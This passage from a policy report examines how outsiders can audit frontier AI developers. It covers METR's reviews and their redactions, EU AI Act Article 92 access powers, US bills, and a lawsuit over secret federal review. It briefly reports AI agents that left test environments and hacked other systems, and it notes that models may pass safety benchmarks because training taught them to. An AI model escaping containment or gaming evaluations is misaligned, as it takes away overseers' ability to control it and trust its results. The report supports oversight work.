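| Misalignment, at Anthropic (October) | The internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it; it removed nothing |
| Research speed-up, at Anthropic (November) | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Any non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

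Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgement at this stage. A financial auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may do well on a safety benchmark because its training taught it to. Other researchers can improve the methods only if they can see the evidence and argue about it. On this view, redaction holds back the science that later audits will depend on.

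### Who can compel access

METR could examine these companies because they agreed to it. In Bovens's terms, it could receive an account and pass judgement in public, but it had no right to answers and could impose no consequences beyond embarrassment. A public authority needs legal powers to compel answers and impose stronger consequences.

The European Commission has the most extensive powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules are separate from the delayed rules on high-risk systems. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, under Article 92 of the Act, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also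 restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, or fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access can lead to a fine.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, although a language model's weights reveal far more about its behaviour than its code does. The phrase "technical means" seems broad enough to include weights, but a developer could dispute that. Outside evaluators can expect less access than the Commission. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) examines the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show they comply. It finds that the code's minimum is query access with limited information and little time, which is enough for only basic assurance. Signatories probably also have to supply versions of the model with fewer safeguards,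 along with the model's written reasoning, which can omit what influenced an answer.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. By 4 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, but Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that day that the Commission planned to open investigations of both companies as soon as that month, over agents that had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest during development, when some of the most serious incidents have happened.

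The United States has no equivalent law. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when investigating unfair or deceptive business practices, and CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. But this power does not establish regular inspections of models. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these so narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, that the Hugging Face breach did not count.

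Members of Congress have proposed three main bills, none of which had become law by early December. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
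| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators in the position most like METR's inside Anthropic, but would do so by law. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden much of state law. Mowshowitz considered it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

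Government reviews of AI models can be as opaque as the models themselves. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the Trump administration in federal court in Washington, accusing it of withholding information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. As in EFF's case about Medicare, the plaintiff wants records of how the government oversees AI. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers examined, which standard they applied or whether they asked any company to make changes.

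A confidential audit can give a regulator enough information to act, but voters have to trust the regulator's summary. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors at least disclose what access they had and which methods they used, because a clean result means little without that information. METR's agreement with Anthropic goes somewhat further, allowing METR to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether METR's findings relied heavily on the missing material. A public regulator could follow the same rule without revealing a trade secret, and a parliamentary committee could then ask to see the withheld evidence in private.
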